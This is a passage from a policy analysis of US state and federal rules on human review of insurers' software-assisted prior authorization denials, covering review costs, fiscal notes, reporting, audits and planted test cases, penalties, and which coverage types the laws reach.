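Maryland's budget staff have estimated the cost of a reviewer who isn't a physician. A 2026 bill, HB 1385, would have a licensed health care professional read patients' records when the state audits insurers' software. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) puts the cost of one such employee at about $118,200 in the first full year, including operating expenses. That is about $66 an hour, or $11 for a ten-minute review. At that rate, the insurer's cost would fall from $2.0 million to about $0.9 million, which is one reason for insurers to prefer laws that accept any competent professional. Private insurers may pay reviewers more than the state does.

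The invented file on the roofer's back scan is a useful check on time per case. That review took 32 minutes, which costs $80 at a physician's rate, so 80,000 such reviews would cost $6.4 million.

Former Cigna executives put the cost of an ordinary denial higher still, at a few hundred dollars. That figure may include letters and administration as well as clinicians' time, but if it is right, $25 is far too low.

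The share of requests facing denial varies between insurers and between services. Anyone drafting a rule in Washington State could start with the prior authorization figures that larger insurers there have had to report every year since 2020, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5395* (2025). The figures cover the services with the most requests, approvals and denials, which may not be typical of the rest.

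| What changes in the example | Cost per review | Annual cost | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a physician spends 10 minutes on each denial | $25 | $2.0 million | 7.4 |
| Physicians review every request | $25 | $25 million | 93 |
| 1.2 seconds per denial | 5 cents | $4,000 | 27 hours of one person's time |
| 32 minutes per denial, as in the invented file | $80 | $6.4 million | 24 |
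| A nonphysician at Maryland's cost | $11 | $0.9 million | 7.4 |
| $200 per denial, within the former executives' range | $200 | $16 million | Depends on the mix of staff |

Doubling any input doubles the cost, but time per case can vary far more than the hourly rate. A plausible error in the hourly rate would change the bill by a factor of two or three, while a ten-minute review costs 500 times as much as a 1.2-second one. Time per case is also the hardest input for outsiders to observe.

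### What the official estimates count

Legislatures publish cost estimates for many of these bills. The estimates cover what the state expects to spend on rules and supervision, but not what insurers would spend on reviewers.

California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates the state's health plans, expected SB 1120 to cost it about $18,000 in the first year and between $3.8 million and $4.8 million in each later year. The figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee and appear in CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024), a collection of the bill's texts and analyses. The Department of Insurance, which oversees the remaining insurers, expected only minor costs. The estimate dates from the spring of 2024, when the bill still required the reviewer to have the same specialty as the requesting doctor or a similar one. Legislators later removed that requirement, so the final act may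 cost the state a different amount.

| Bill | Official estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (law) | $18,000, then $3.8–4.8 million a year | The health plan regulator |
| California SB 999 (2024 bill on mental health reviews) | $1.6 million, then $4.0–4.4 million a year | The same regulator, with 5 positions rising to 13 |
| California AB 2431 (2026 bill on downcoding) | About $1.4–1.7 million a year | The same regulator |
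| Maryland HB 1385 (2026 bill) | $99,700, rising to $134,800 by fiscal 2031 | One licensed auditor |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 (law) | $0 | State agencies, using existing staff |
| Alabama SB 63 (law) | No dollar figure | The insurance department's extra work |

Maryland's HB 1385 follows up on the state's 2025 law, HB 820, which requires insurers to review their tools' performance at least every quarter. The formula above omits the cost of these reviews because that cost doesn't depend on the number of requests.

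Reviewers' time can't explain the gap between the California and Colorado estimates, since neither includes it. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026) assumes that the state's Division of Insurance can write the rules and read insurers' disclosures within its current budget. The staff also found that the law largely codifies what the state's Medicaid agency already does. A zero in a fiscal note therefore means that the state asked for no new money, and an insurer in Colorado could still have to spend a lot on reviewers.

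In Alabama, fines could offset part of the department's costs, according to the Alabama Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026), but the maximum fine is $5,000. The insurer in the example would save $2 million a year by skipping its reviews, 400 times the maximum fine. The law would deter it only if the state treated each denial as a separate violation or could impose a heavier penalty.

### From the regulator's budget to premiums

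In its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2024) of SB 999, the California Department of Finance calculates that each extra $1 million of spending by the regulator adds two cents to the assessments that full-service health plans pay, presumably for each member. At that rate, even the highest annual cost estimate for SB 1120 would add less than ten cents. The department still opposed SB 999, partly because health plans would probably pass the cost on through higher premiums. It also objected that the year's spending plan hadn't included the money, which seems the stronger complaint.

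The department was more worried about *SB 294* (2024), another bill on mental health coverage, and warned that its costs could "significantly" raise what enrollees pay for health care.

Even small public costs can stall a bill. According to the state hospital association, WSHA, Washington's SB 5395 stalled in 2025 over state budget concerns, and supporters worked with legislators and agencies to reduce its cost before it advanced again. The 2025 version applied to Medicaid plans and would have required the state's Medicaid agency to collect quarterly reports and decide which services no longer needed prior authorization. The law that passed covers private insurers and public employees' health programs, according to the Washington Senate Democrats. Leaving out Medicaid probably accounts for some of the saving.

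In California, the regulator's costs also held up two bills meant to reduce paperwork, SB 277 and SB 516, according to the California Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap Up* (2025). SB 516 would have excused clinicians from prior authorization if an insurer had approved at least 90 percent of their requests in the past year, and ended prior authorization for services that insurers approve 95 percent of the time. The state's estimate of its own costs would not have included the hours clinics would have saved.

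### Waiting and paperwork

Review also makes patients wait. When software may approve requests immediately, only the patients facing denial wait for a person, which is 80,000 people in the example. If a law required a person to review every request, the other 920,000 would wait too. A one-day delay for each of them adds up to about 2,500 years of waiting, nearly all of it for care that the software had already found acceptable.

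The wait depends much more on staffing than on the ten minutes that a review takes. The example needs 7.4 physicians, and an insurer might well round down and hire seven. Seven physicians can review 75,600 cases a year, which would leave 4,400 unreviewed at the end of the year. At their normal pace, they would take about three weeks to clear that backlog. Patients would have to wait unless their state has a rule like Nebraska's, where care counts as authorized once reviewers miss their deadline. The insurer would then pay for some care that it might otherwise have denied.

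Some of the harm never appears in an insurer's figures. *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats a warning that improper denials may lead patients to abandon care, and that prior authorization may discourage patients from seeking care and doctors from recommending it. If a doctor doesn't order a scan because the last three requests failed, the insurer has no request or denial to record. A physician-review rule can't help that patient directly, though doctors might order more freely if they came to trust the reviewers.

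Clinics spend time on every request, whether or not anyone reviews it. Suppose, again for illustration, that clinic staff spend 15 minutes on each request and cost $40 an hour. The million requests would cost clinics $10 million, five times what the insurer spends on reviewing denials. If the insurer dropped prior authorization for a service that its software always approves, its physicians would save no time, because they never see those requests, but clinics would save $10 per request. Measures like SB 516 and physician-review laws therefore mostly address different costs.

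Review rules can also add to a clinic's work. If a reviewer must read the complete notes, the clinic has to send them, and a telephone call between two doctors takes up both doctors' time. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute call costs each side $25. Washington's SB 5395 originally required insurers to offer such a conversation after a denial, and supporters testified that it would speed up the process. A Senate committee removed the requirement in 2025.

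Cigna expected patients to appeal 5 percent of PxDx denials. At that rate, clinics in the example would have to help with 4,000 appeals. If each took half an hour of a doctor's time, the total cost would be $300,000. Better first reviews would prevent some of those appeals, and the time clinics saved would offset part of the insurer's spending.

### Which denials are still worth issuing

The cost of review discourages insurers from denying cheap care. If a review costs $25, for example, an insurer loses $5 by refusing a $20 blood test.

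The nerve-damage test on Cigna's PxDx list shows how much the cost of review matters. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each of some 17,800 extra denials a year. If each denial had required a ten-minute physician review at $25, the reviews would have cost about $445,000, and Cigna would still have come out almost $2 million ahead. If each had cost $200, as an ordinary denial does, the total would have been $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money. A rule that added only a quick look by a physician would therefore not have prevented these denials. Only a more expensive review would have protected the patients, by making the denials unprofitable whether or not the reviewer found any mistakes.

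This effect limits what the rule can cost an insurer. An insurer would give up a denial only when paying for the care is cheaper than reviewing the request, so abandoned denials can only reduce the $2 million in the example. But the insurer pays more when reviewers find mistakes, because it then has to cover care it would have refused.

Patients and the public might see the abandoned denials differently. Some of the tests would have been unnecessary, and paying for them is a waste even when it costs less than arguing about them. However, the cheaper the service, the less money an insurer can waste on it per patient.

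### When a review pays for itself

The cost of a review has to be set against the mistakes that it prevents. A review is worth its cost if

*error rate × catch rate × harm avoided > cost of the review*

If 5 percent of recommended denials are wrong (the error rate) and reviewers reverse half of those (the catch rate), one review in forty reverses a wrong denial. A $25 review is then worth its cost if the harm avoided, meaning the dollar value to the patient of stopping a wrong denial, averages more than $1,000.

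The totals lead to the same result. The software in the example recommends 4,000 wrong denials a year, and reviewers reverse 2,000 of them at a cost of $2 million. The table shows how large the harm must be to justify the cost of review under other assumptions. One column is for reviewers who catch a third of the wrong denials, roughly the rate at which the dermatology physicians caught a language model's wrong answers. Another is for a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software.

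| Share of recommended denials that are wrong | Reviewer catches 5% | Reviewer catches a third | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25,000 | $3,750 | $2,500 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $2,500 | $375 | $250 |

The harm from a wrong denial is the hardest number to estimate. For the patient whose foot had become weak, a refused scan could mean permanent nerve damage, and almost anyone would value avoiding that at far more than $1,000. Nick van Terheyden had already had his vitamin D test when Cigna refused to pay for it, so the harm was the $350 bill and seven months of argument. If only the $350 counts as harm and reviewers catch half the errors, more than 14 percent of such denials would have to be wrong for a $25 review to pay for itself. The case for physician review is therefore stronger before care than after it, and stronger for a spinal operation than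 for a blood test.

The harm avoided should be counted net of the cost of the care, because someone still has to pay for it. If a scan is worth $5,000 to the patient and costs $1,000 to provide, preventing its denial gains $4,000.

Reviewers also approve some requests that the software was right to deny. Suppose they do this for 2 percent of such requests, and each approval wastes $500. That adds about $9.50 to the cost of an average review and raises the break-even harm from $1,000 to $1,380. Appeals would have corrected some wrong denials anyway, which reduces the benefit of review, but only a little because few patients appeal.

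A very cheap review can pass this test and still be nearly useless. At 1.2 seconds a denial, the review costs five cents. If the physician catches one of every thousand wrong denials, the break-even harm is $1,000, the same as for the ten-minute review. But the quick review helps four patients a year, while the slower one helps 2,000. A legislature that looked only at the ratio of benefit to cost might see no difference between them, so it should also consider how many wrong denials each review misses.

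### Who should pay

The insurer in the example spends $2 million on reviewers and then pays for the 2,000 treatments that would have been denied without them. If those treatments cost $1,000 each, the insurer spends $4 million in total. Patients get most of the benefit, and clinics get some because they file fewer appeals. An insurer could therefore decline to pay for careful review even when it easily passes the break-even test. If the million requests came from a million members and the insurer passed on the whole cost, premiums would rise by $4 per member per year. Reviewing every request would cost $25 per member, not counting any treatments.

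Insurers have mostly objected to particular provisions. When California debated SB 1120, the California Association of Health Plans and two other industry groups accepted much of the bill but said that requiring a reviewer in the requesting doctor's specialty would "only add more costs to the health care system". That requirement was the part of the bill most likely to be expensive, since specialists cost more and are harder to find. The groups also argued that patients who disagree with a reviewer can already ask for an independent medical review. The Assembly's health committee recommended deleting the requirement, saying it would hold reviews involving AI to a stricter standard than other reviews.

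The groups had also objected to an early version that required a physician to "supervise" AI tools that inform decisions, including approvals. They asked for "monitor" instead, according to an analysis that CalMatters reproduces. Monitoring could cost millions of dollars less, because a physician could do it by checking a sample, while supervising would cost close to $25 million in the example if it means looking at each case.

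In Washington, insurers' representatives testified that the data did not suggest that AI was being used to deny prior authorizations. If insurers are not using it that way, a rule against denials by AI alone should cost them almost nothing. The representatives also argued, on firmer grounds, that limits on how often insurers could update their criteria would delay care.

Washington's medical association, which helped develop SB 5395 with the hospital association and a surgical group, says that prior authorization delays care and raises physicians' costs. On that view, an insurer that questions a doctor's order should pay someone qualified to review it. Insurers reply that prior authorization holds down premiums by reducing spending on unnecessary care. Both claims can be true, but we can't work out from either how long a reviewer should spend on a file.

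Doctors and hospitals are less enthusiastic about review when they have to do the reviewing. In North Carolina, a Senate version of House Bill 565 would bar insurers from denying care based solely on an AI review, and bar health care providers from using AI to bill for more expensive services unless a human medical provider approves. Its sponsor, Senator Amy Galey, argued that automated billing raises costs for insurers, public programs and taxpayers, according to WHQR's *NC Senate looks to restrict AI in healthcare billing, insurance*. The state's hospital association replied that AI cuts "time-consuming and costly administrative burdens" and gives clinicians more time for patients. In California, insurers made much the same argument for their own software.

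## Checking that reviews are really done

The insurer in the cost example would save about $2 million a year by skipping its reviews, and its denial letters could look the same. To find out whether anyone read the files, a regulator needs evidence from inside the insurer, and so does the insurer's own medical director. State laws rely mostly on disclosure, filed statistics and the power to inspect the software. File audits, time logs and planted test cases would reveal more about the reviewers, but legislators have written much less about these methods.

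### Telling patients and doctors

Nebraska insurers must tell doctors and enrollees that they use AI in utilization review and say so on their websites, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Utah insurers will have to describe their use of AI on their websites and report it to the state from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The same article found no explicit disclosure requirement in Georgia's law. Iowa requires a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, but only for the doctor who made the request. New Hampshire's HB 1406, which would have required denial notices to record any AI assistance, did not become law.

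A notice on a website is the same for every request, so a patient can't learn from it whether software played a part in their denial or whether anyone opened their notes. A rule about what the denial letter must contain is more useful. In the presentation *Definitions of Terms used by the MIA*, Butler, who heads the appeals unit at Maryland's insurance regulator, explains that a denial there must give the specific facts and criteria behind it. The insurer can't rely solely on a phrase such as "not medically necessary". The treating doctor can then compare the stated facts with the patient's record.

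### The figures insurers file

Maryland collects figures on adverse determinations every quarter. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) added a question about whether the insurer used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making the decision. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) put the question on the form, and the first reports with an answer were due on January 30, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. Insurers should have answered it four times by now. The state's public dashboard breaks down denials by insurer, year and service, but none of the eight tabs described on the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* page covers the use of software.

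Larger insurers in Washington must report the percentage of denials "aided by artificial intelligence" every year. The first figures were due by October 1, 2026, and cover the 2025 plan year, before most of the new law applied. The latest public report, the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 Health plan prior authorization data report* (2026), is dated January 1, so it does not include them. The next one may not either, because the Washington State Legislature required the report to give trends in requests, approvals and denials but did not clearly require the AI share.

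The two states' answers won't be comparable. Maryland's question covers any software, and since nearly every denial passes through a program, an honest insurer might answer yes almost every time. But Maryland also forbids software to deny care, so a yes invites questions about whether the insurer broke that rule, and some insurers may answer no on the grounds that their software only informed the decision. Washington counts only machine learning, which would leave out a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. It doesn't define "aided", although the commissioner could settle by rule whether sorting a request into a queue counts.

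A 2026 Maryland bill, HB 795, would have gone further. The Maryland General Assembly summary describes reports on patients' appeals of denials made with software, which would have allowed a comparison with other denials. The sponsor withdrew the bill on February 23, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

Filed statistics also depend on how insurers label their denials. Maryland's reports cover only denials for medical necessity. According to Butler, a denial for an excluded service or an improper code is a "coverage decision" and isn't counted. The Maryland Hospital Association (2026) has asked a state workgroup to collect every kind of denial, with the reason and the time taken. Hospitals gain when insurers deny less, but they are right that the current reports leave a gap. If an insurer relabels medical necessity denials as coverage decisions, the reported number falls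 without any benefit to patients.

Medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, gave for denying in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Administrative reasons made up 25 percent, and "other" made up 36 percent.

Even a complete denial rate can mislead. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and Elevance 3.0, so each denied about 13 requests for every 100 enrollees. An insurer can lower its rate by requiring authorization for care that it always approves, so regulators should ask for the number of requests and denials as well as the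 percentage denied.

Detailed figures can lead to action. Massachusetts ordered a special examination in 2025, which wasn't about AI, and collected counts for each type of service, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The state published its analysis in 2026 and then barred prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy, where its data showed many requests and high approval rates. Iowa passed a law in 2025 that requires insurers to file prior authorization data each year for publication. Utah's annual figures on incomplete requests will also include average processing times and prescription drug data starting in 2027, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute.

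### Appeals and reversals

An appeal gives a denial a second review, so a high reversal rate seems to show that the first reviewers did poor work. The table below gives the newest figures. The Maryland row comes from *Attorney General Brown Announces Health Education and Advocacy Unit*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, and the other rows come from KFF.

| Plans and period | Insurers denied | Patients or doctors appealed | Insurers reversed, of those appealed |
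|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% (85 million claims) | Under 1% of denials | 34% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization, 2025 | 18% of standard requests | Not reported | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% (4.1 million requests) | 11.5% of denials | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | 12% of standard requests | Not reported | 67% |
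| Maryland, ten-year average | Not given | 10% of denials | 55% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows don't show a trend, because the 2025 row covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers. KFF also weighted that row by enrollment, which gives more influence to insurers like UnitedHealth that receive few requests per enrollee and deny a larger share of them.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake, since the clinic may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. The reversal rate also depends on how the appeal works. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically gets every denial the plan upholds on appeal. KFF cites federal inspectors who suggested that this makes plans review the first appeal more carefully, which may help explain why Medicare Advantage plans reverse denials more often than marketplace insurers.

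The larger problem is who appeals. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200, and the insurer reverses 180 of those, a reversal rate of 90 percent. If every appeal reaches the right answer, each row of the next table would produce those numbers.

| Denials that were really wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 180, or 18% of them | 20, or 0.02% of them |
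| 20,000 (20%) | 180, or 0.9% | 20, or 0.025% |
| 90,000 (90%) | 180, or 0.2% | 20, or 0.2% |

The error rate is 90 percent only if patients with good cases and patients with bad ones are equally likely to appeal. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the rate could be 1 percent. The data show only that at least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right, so the error rate is between 0.18 and 99.98 percent. The 90 percent claim about nH Predict has the same weakness.

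More appeals only slowly narrow the range of estimates for the share of denials that were wrong. The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 imply that insurers reversed about 9 percent of all their denials on appeal and upheld about 2 percent. Nobody appealed the rest. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent.

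Patients who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Chatlani (2025) reported in the Stateline article *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* that Pennsylvania's state review program overturned half of 517 denials in its first year. Those patients had found the program and filled in its form, so the state can't infer from the result how often insurers wrongly deny other patients.

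### Inspecting the software

The Texas Legislature gave the insurance commissioner the broadest power, to "audit and inspect at any time" how a company that reviews requests uses automated decision systems. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the bill doesn't expressly grant any new authority to make rules. The commissioner would have to use existing powers to specify which records a company must keep. Without such a rule, an inspector may find few records to examine.

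California and Maryland allow inspection of the tool itself. Washington allows inspection of the insurer's "policies and procedures" for using AI, which is narrower because the insurer may not follow them in practice. The commissioners' model bulletin covers more. According to KFF, it says regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a system, how the insurer uses it and what results it produces, and may request records of testing and audits.

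Maryland insurers must also file a plan that describes how they will use the software and who will oversee it. The General Assembly added a requirement that the tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm to an enrollee", which is too vague to audit because approving an operation that has a bad outcome would arguably violate it.

For a rule-based program, an inspector can read the rules and ask a clinician whether they make sense. Reading a machine-learning model's code would reveal much less, so the inspector would do better to run a set of patient files through it and look at the answers. The set should include a file like that of the patient whose weak foot is mentioned only on the last page. The inspector should also see the screen that reviewers see, with any targets or warnings on it. These checks help establish how often the software is wrong, but not whether a physician corrected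 it.

### Reading a random sample of files

To find out how often final decisions are wrong, an auditor has to read some of them. The regulator should choose the files, because an insurer would choose its best. The sample should come from a complete list of denials, including those the insurer classed as paperwork denials, and the insurer should have only a few days to produce the files so that nobody has time to revise them.

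Appealed denials are not a random sample. Suppose independent clinicians instead reread 400 denials drawn at random from the 100,000 and find that 20, or 5 percent, were wrong. With the usual margin of error, the true rate is between about 3 and 8 percent, which means the insurer wrongly denied about 3,000 to 8,000 patients. The 200 appeals showed only that the number was between 180 and almost all 100,000. If the clinicians found no wrong denials in the 400, the true rate would very probably be below 1 percent.

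A sample of 400 files gives nearly the same precision for 100,000 denials as for a million, so larger insurers don't need larger samples. Rereading 400 files would cost about $32,000 at the physician's rate used earlier, if each took 32 minutes like the invented roofer's file. A sample drawn evenly from all denials would contain mostly cheap services, so a regulator worried about spinal surgery should draw a separate sample of those denials.

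Physicians disagree about close cases, so an auditor who counts every disagreement as an error will count too many. The clinicians should decide each case before they see the insurer's decision. Two of them should read each file, and the auditor should count a denial as wrong only when both would have approved the care. Maryland already has reviewers who could do this. According to Butler, the state contracts with three independent review organizations, which must assign an unbiased provider in the right specialty to each complaint. They see only denials that someone has complained about, but the regulator could also send them a random sample of other denials if its budget and legal powers allow.

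### Time logs

Insurers' computers can record when a reviewer opens a file, which pages appear on the screen and when the reviewer signs. Such a log can show that nobody read the file, as Cigna's internal records seem to, but it can't prove that a reviewer did.

An auditor has reason to question denials signed without opening the notes, long runs of signatures a few seconds apart, and several files open at once under one reviewer's name. An auditor can also add up each reviewer's logged minutes and compare the total with the hours that person worked. The average time per review is less useful. If a reviewer signs nine denials in a second each and spends 100 minutes on a tenth, the average is about ten minutes.

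Regulators shouldn't confuse the time a physician spends on a request with response time, which many insurers already publish. KFF found that the median standard request took about a day in 2025. A request answered in a day could have waited 23 hours in a queue and had one second of a physician's attention. Washington's reports include average response times, which matter to patients, but not how long reviewers spent.

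### Planted cases

The override rate, the share of automated recommendations that the reviewer changes, is easy to collect and tempting to use. Suppose the software at each of two insurers recommends 100,000 denials.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Software's wrong recommendations | 1,000 (1%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Share of those that the reviewers catch | All | 5% |
| Recommendations reversed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
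| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Patients wrongly denied | 0 | 19,000 |

The override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch, so you can't work out either one from it alone. Needless reversals also raise the rate. Even if the software made no errors, a reviewer who reversed one denial in every hundred at random would have an override rate of 1 percent. If a regulator required a minimum rate, insurers could meet it with random reversals.

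An auditor can measure the catch rate directly by planting cases. The auditor puts a file with a recommendation known to be wrong into the reviewer's queue and checks whether the reviewer reverses it. Detecting smaller differences in the catch rate takes more planted cases.

| What the auditor wants to know | Planted cases |
|---|---|
| Does this reviewer catch everything, or 5 percent? | 2 |
| Does this reviewer catch 90 percent, or 50? | 20, with a pass mark of 15 |
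| Does this reviewer catch 80 percent, or 60? | About 55, with a pass mark of 39 or 40 |
| What is the catch rate, to within 10 points? | About 100 |
| What is the catch rate, to within 5 points? | About 400 |

Two cases are enough for the first question because a reviewer who catches 5 percent of errors would catch both only once in 400 attempts. With 20 cases, a reviewer who catches 90 percent would fail about 1 percent of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 2 percent of the time. With 55 cases, each kind of mistake happens about 5 percent of the time.

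In the cost example, each physician handles almost 11,000 denials a year, so adding 55 planted cases for each would increase the work by half a percent. Reviewing them would cost less than $10,000 a year for all seven physicians, plus the cost of preparing the cases.

The catch rate also makes it possible to estimate the software's error rate from the override rate. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and reverse 1 percent of real recommendations, the software is probably wrong about 2 percent of the time. The estimate is rougher when the catch rate is low. Reviewers who caught 5 of 100 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent, so with the same 1 percent reversal rate, the software's error rate could be anywhere from 9 to 60 percent. Even that rough estimate is enough for a medical director to act on.

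The best source of planted cases is the insurer's own past mistakes, such as denials that it reversed on appeal because the answer was already in the notes. Invented errors tend to be too obvious and would make the reviewers look better than they are. The auditor should remove the patient's identity, make sure that no denial letter goes out, and spread the cases through the year, because people who see many errors in a week start looking for them. A conscientious reviewer may call the treating doctor, so someone has to be ready to answer as that doctor. The auditor should also include some correct denials to find out how often reviewers reverse them.

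A medical director can start planting test cases without waiting for a regulator. Maryland insurers must already review their tools' performance every quarter, and planted cases would fit within that review. Telling reviewers afterward which ones they missed would also give them feedback they rarely get from appeals.

### Penalties

Large insurers can easily absorb state fines, as Chatlani points out, so the size of a fine matters less than whether the state charges it for each unread denial. Skipping a ten-minute review saves $25. If the state audits an insurer one year in five and fines it only for that year's denials, the fine has to exceed $125 per unread file to make skipping reviews unprofitable. If Alabama fined each unread denial separately, its $5,000 maximum would be more than enough, since an insurer that skipped reviews would lose money on average even with a one in 100 chance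 of getting caught.

Most of the state laws are less than two years old, and the public record so far shows more reporting than penalties. Maryland's commissioner must list violations and actions taken in an annual summary, so the first cases may appear there. The federal government has collected marketplace denial data since the 2015 plan year but has not used it to oversee insurers, according to KFF. The Labor Department's settlement over bulk denials shows that a penalty can help patients, because the money went into a fund for the people affected.

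Ordering an insurer to review its denials again may work better than fining it. If a sample shows that 5 percent were wrong, the regulator still doesn't know who the thousands of other wrongly denied patients are. Rereading every denial from that period, with an outside clinician checking a sample, would find many of them and cost the insurer at least what it saved by not reading the denials the first time.

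Regulators should be most careful about punishing poor results on planted cases, because an insurer that runs its own tests will choose easy cases if a low catch rate brings an automatic fine. Heavy penalties are better suited to insurers that falsify logs, withhold files or tell the state that physicians reviewed denials they never opened.

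## Which patients a state rule protects

A state can audit and fine an insurer only over the plans it has the power to regulate. Two neighbors in Seattle might have the same insurer's name on their cards, ask for the same back scan and get the same automated recommendation to deny it, yet Washington's review law might protect only one of them. Whether the law applies depends on who pays for the patient's care, which some patients don't know.

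| Coverage | People | Does a state review law apply? | Federal rule on reviewing a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that people buy themselves, and employer plans bought from an insurer | Individual buyers and a minority of workers with job-based coverage | Yes | Right to appeal and to external review |
| Self-funded plans of private employers | Most workers with job-based coverage | Probably not | A "full and fair" review |
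| Medicare Advantage | More than 35 million | No | Software must consider individual circumstances, and a professional must review medical denials |
| Traditional Medicare | Under 35 million | No | A clinician reviews denials in a six-state test |
| Medicaid managed care | Most people on Medicaid | Only if the statute or the state's contract extends to it | "An individual" with suitable expertise decides |

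Medicare covers 70 million people in all, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, so its two halves are about the same size.

### Private insurance and ERISA

State review laws apply as written to individual policies and to employer plans in which the insurer collects a premium and pays the claims. ERISA, the federal benefits law, overrides state laws that relate to private employers' plans, except for laws that regulate insurance. That exception lets states regulate the policies employers buy, but it doesn't cover self-funded plans, because an employer that pays the claims itself doesn't count as an insurer. This holds even though the same insurers often process claims for self-funded plans. KFF expects ERISA to override state laws on AI in claims review for these plans. Plans that state and local governments run for their own staff fall outside ERISA, which is why Washington could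 include public employees in its act.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software makes or recommends the decision. The department's rules require a plan to consult a health care professional when a patient appeals a denial that involved medical judgment. They don't require this for the first denial, which is the only one most patients get.

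The older rules can still apply to mass denials. The Labor Department sued the administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk, arguing that it had broken ERISA's claims rules and its fiduciary duty to act in the members' interest. The company settled, so another administrator could still contest the argument in court. KFF reports that members have not yet succeeded in suits that accuse employers of breaching their duties over health plans. The PxDx plaintiffs are suing the administrator, Cigna, which may be a better target.

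An employer that wants physician review can require it now in its contract with the administrator, using Arizona's or Utah's wording. It can also ask for the time logs and planted test cases that a careful regulator would want. ERISA already requires employers to monitor the companies they hire.

### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Federal law lets states regulate little in Medicare Advantage beyond insurers' licenses and finances, so the judge in the nH Predict case dismissed several state-law claims. The 2024 federal rule on individual circumstances and professional review is similar to California's statute, but it is open to interpretation. In the back-scan case, the software used the patient's own notes and missed only the last page, so a plan could claim that it had considered the patient's circumstances. The Biden administration proposed further rules on bias in these tools in 2024,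 but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

Congress may soon add to the rule. On December 2, 2026, the House passed H.R. 3514, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026). The bill would create a standard electronic process for prior authorization, increase oversight of how plans use it, and let the federal health department set deadlines, including for "real-time" decisions. The published summary includes no requirement about who reviews a denial. A physician who reads the notes can't answer in real time as software can, so the department would have to say whether real-time decisions may include denials. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

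Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, has a shorter rule. Most enrollees belong to managed care organizations, private companies that a state pays to cover them. When such a company denies care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make the decision. Read literally, this is stricter than the Medicare Advantage rule, which only requires a person to review the decision. But the Medicaid rule doesn't require anyone to open a file, so doctors who signed denials as Cigna's did with PxDx might still satisfy it.

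States have more say over Medicaid than over Medicare because they write the Medicaid contracts, subject to federal approval. A state could use those contracts, without passing a statute, to require its Medicaid companies to disclose their software or to have a clinician read the patient's notes before a denial. Washington's legislators left Medicaid out of their review law, but the state's Medicaid agency could still ask for much the same thing in its next contract negotiations.

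### WISeR, Medicare's six-state test

Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year test of prior authorization called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The test covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A different technology company reviews requests in each state, and CMS invited the companies to use AI.

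The program applies to 13 services that the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS left out emergency care and treatments that can't safely wait. In April it also postponed two services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal stenosis, "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

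CMS had reason to review some of these claims more closely. Traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on WISeR services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

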